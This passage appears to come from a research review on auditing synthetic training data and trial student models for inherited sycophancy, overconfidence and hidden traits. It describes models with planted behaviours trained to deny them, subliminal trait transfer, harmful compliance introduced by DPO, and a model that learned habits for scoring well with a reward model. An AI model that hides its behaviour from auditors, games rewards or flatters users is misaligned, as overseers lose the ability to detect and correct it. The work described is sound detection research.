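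*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes STIFLE, a method for discovering subliminal traits without specifying them in advance. It needs example datasets that carry hidden traits in a variety of tasks, and the researchers made theirs with animal preferences. Those preferences are very different from a generator's slight tendency to agree too readily.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to forecast, before any training, which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken on a preference dataset. Goodfire reports that the forecasts fitted the actual changes with an R² of 0.9. That is a strong result, but a good fit across many behaviours does not guarantee an accurate forecast for each one. After the experiments with AI agents' records, Dixit still listed discovering a dataset's hidden traits as future work.

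### Tracing a fault to its examples

If a developer already has a student with a known fault, attribution methods can look for the examples that caused it. The probe-based method of Xiao and Aranguri compares two differences in activations, both computed with the model from before DPO:

b = mean over test prompts of [h(response after DPO) − h(response before DPO)]

dᵢ = h(chosen responseᵢ) − h(rejected responseᵢ).

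The vector b describes how the model's behaviour changed, and dᵢ describes what pair i rewards. The score of pair i is the cosine similarity between b and dᵢ. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction it moved.

The fault in their case was compliance with harmful requests. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with certain requests that it had previously refused, but only when the user added an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri built b from 150 such prompts and ranked all 378,000 preference pairs. They then changed the data and repeated DPO:

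| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63 |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78 |
| Drop the 4 worst of the 20 generator models | 84 |

Deleting pairs did not lower scores on mathematics, instruction following or a test for needless refusals, but swapping their labels lowered the mathematics score slightly. Once the researchers had built the probe, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for the judge model. The probe worked better than the other two methods when the researchers removed many pairs, but worse with the smallest deletion.

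The last row of the table matters most for a developer choosing generators. Adding up the evidence by source worked better than picking out single pairs, but the developer can do this only if they recorded which model wrote each response.

The examples in this case were easy to recognise because, in the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In OLMo 3, sycophancy had no such visible pattern, and the same method hardly reduced it.

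*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* suggests that the failure in OLMo 3 is more typical than exceptional. The researchers used judge models, probes and methods based on activations and gradients to choose which examples to delete, but on most behaviours none did better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the 10 per cent that the methods selected did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often. The methods did work in a check where the researchers had mixed openly bad data into harmless data, and the judge did best.

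*Concept Influence* reports more success by attributing behaviour to a trait direction instead of to single test answers. Models trained on a full dataset of insecure code scored about 1 per cent on a measure of "evil" behaviour, while those trained on the subset the method selected scored about 10 per cent. The method's advantage broadly held for sycophancy too. These results suggest that attribution can find the most harmful part of a dataset when the harm is concentrated there, but they don't show that it can find a signal spread evenly across the dataset.

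Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find faults without specifying one in advance. They computed the similarity between many test prompts and training pairs, then sorted both into clusters. One group of clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept, and others contained changes of format or longer greetings. They call the method promising but do not claim that it would have found the original fault by itself.

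### Training a trial student

Attribution and any direct test of what a student learns from the data both require a trained student. A developer can train a trial student on a generator's outputs before committing to the full run.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used this idea to find out whether synthetic text leaks private records. They put 3,000 made-up texts, called canaries, into the training data of Gemma 3 12B, in their main tests ten times each. The trained model then wrote 100,000 emails. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those emails and computed, for each canary c,

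s(c) = ln p_trained(c) − ln p_original(c).

If the emails carry traces of the canaries, this score tends to be higher for those canaries than for 3,000 similar texts that neither model trained on. The trained copy detected such traces far better than an earlier method that counted pairs of adjacent tokens in the emails. Mitchell and colleagues explain that training adds up influences too faint to detect in any one email, and they suggest a link to subliminal learning.

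To audit for a trait, a developer would replace the canaries with a behavioural test. The developer would train one trial student on the generator's outputs and a control student on another model's responses to the same prompts, then run the pushback and calibration tests on both. The experiments with OLMo 3 and Gemini used much the same design, but they used full-size students and were done for research rather than routine screening.

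A trial that trains on too little data can miss the fault, and may need more testing to find it. In OLMo 3, 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised sycophancy only from 12 to 14 per cent, an increase that takes about 4,400 questions per model to detect. With 50,000 pairs the rate reached 27 per cent, and detecting that increase would take about 105 questions.

The choice of trial student also affects what an audit can detect. When a Qwen2.5 teacher passed on its preference for cats through numbers, only the student of the same size picked it up. A smaller trial student could therefore miss traits that depend on a shared starting model. The real student's own starting model is the safest but most expensive choice. Mitchell and colleagues used a second model as large as the first and leave open whether a smaller one would work.

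### Looking for unexpected traits in the trial student

A behavioural test finds only what the developer thought to test. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look instead at how training changed the model's response to unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

δ_j = mean over 10,000 random texts of [h_after,j − h_before,j].

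They then translate δ_j into the words it most resembles, and also add it to the trained model's activations to exaggerate what the model learned. A GPT-5 agent that studied the results and could send five prompts to the models from before and after training identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent with 50 prompts but no information about activations did so for 39 per cent.

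One of the 33 models was a Qwen student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The agent identified this preference without prompting the student, although no human or judge could have detected it in the numbers.

The method works because narrow training leaves a strong and constant bias. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as training text, the agents' average grades fell to or below the level for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. It helps if an auditor trains the trial student on the suspect outputs alone, but a general assistant's data are already varied, so the method is better suited to a narrow batch, such as a generator's mathematics solutions.

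Automated investigators can also question the trial student. Sheshadri and colleagues tested such investigators on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and deference to users who are wrong, and had been further trained not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. For the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

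The agent reliably found flattery, which appears in ordinary replies. It found deference in only 17 of 64 runs, because deference often takes several turns to appear. When the agent could read transcripts of longer conversations conducted by an auditing program called Petri, it found deference in 41 of 64 runs. But the transcripts lowered its success rate across all behaviours to 30.9 per cent, because it relied on them and explored less. Agents also mistook a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation for a sycophantic one.

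A trial student has not been trained to hide its faults, so it should be easier to audit than these models. But an inherited fault may be much weaker than a planted one. And if one of ten guesses is correct, the developer still has to rule out the other nine.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one base model into nearly 700 models with known behaviours. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these models, makes it describe the behaviour it learned. The adapter also works on new models fine-tuned from the same base. It produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models.

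An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of AuditBench runs, against 53 per cent for the next-best method in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues, who corrected a data error and retrained some of their models, report 58 per cent for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be small. When tested on a model that had learned 52 habits to score well with a reward model, the adapter revealed 16 of these habits but never the aim of scoring well.

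The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models with no specially trained behaviour, it tended to report behaviours from its own training examples. An auditor should therefore apply it to a control student as well and consider only the differences between the two sets of results. The adapter is also less reliable in small models. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Building an adapter is far too expensive for a single audit, but a developer who starts many students from the same base could reuse it.

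### An order of checks

No study has tested a complete audit of a generator's outputs for sycophancy or calibration. The order below starts with the checks that take the least work and uses methods that require a trained student only on data that pass the earlier checks.

| Check | Sycophancy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record which model wrote each response | Proposed | Proposed |
| 2. Test the generator under pushback and compare its confidence with its accuracy | Tested: the teachers' log-ratio broadly predicted 15 students' rates | Partly tested: students copied stated confidence, but there is no comparable predictor |
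| 3. Search a sample of outputs and have a judge read it | Tested: judges found almost nothing in OLMo 3 | Partly tested: removing claims that the student did not know made its answers more reliable |
| 4. Compare trait directions with another generator's answers to the same prompts | Partly tested: sycophancy separated two datasets, with no link shown to the student's behaviour | Partly tested: overconfidence rose with wrongness, with no link shown to the student's gap |
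| 5. Train a trial student and a control, then repeat the tests from step 2 | Tested with full-size students; smaller stand-ins are only proposed | Tested with full-size students; smaller stand-ins are only proposed |
| 6. Search the trial student for unexpected traits | Tested on planted flattery and deference, not on inherited sycophancy | Proposed |
| 7. Trace any fault to its source and change the data | Tested: filtering mostly failed, and changing the teachers worked | Tested: replacing the stated confidence worked |

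A bad result at step 2 is reason enough to try another generator or another pair of teachers before any training. The audit should continue even if step 3 gives a good result, because OLMo 3's preference data would have passed that step.

If the trial student and the trait directions disagree, the trial student's result should be given more weight, because it shows the effect of training on the data. That result applies only to the training method used in the trial. In OLMo 3, DPO raised sycophancy more than twice as much as training the model to imitate the same chosen responses did, so a developer who changes the method has to repeat the trial.
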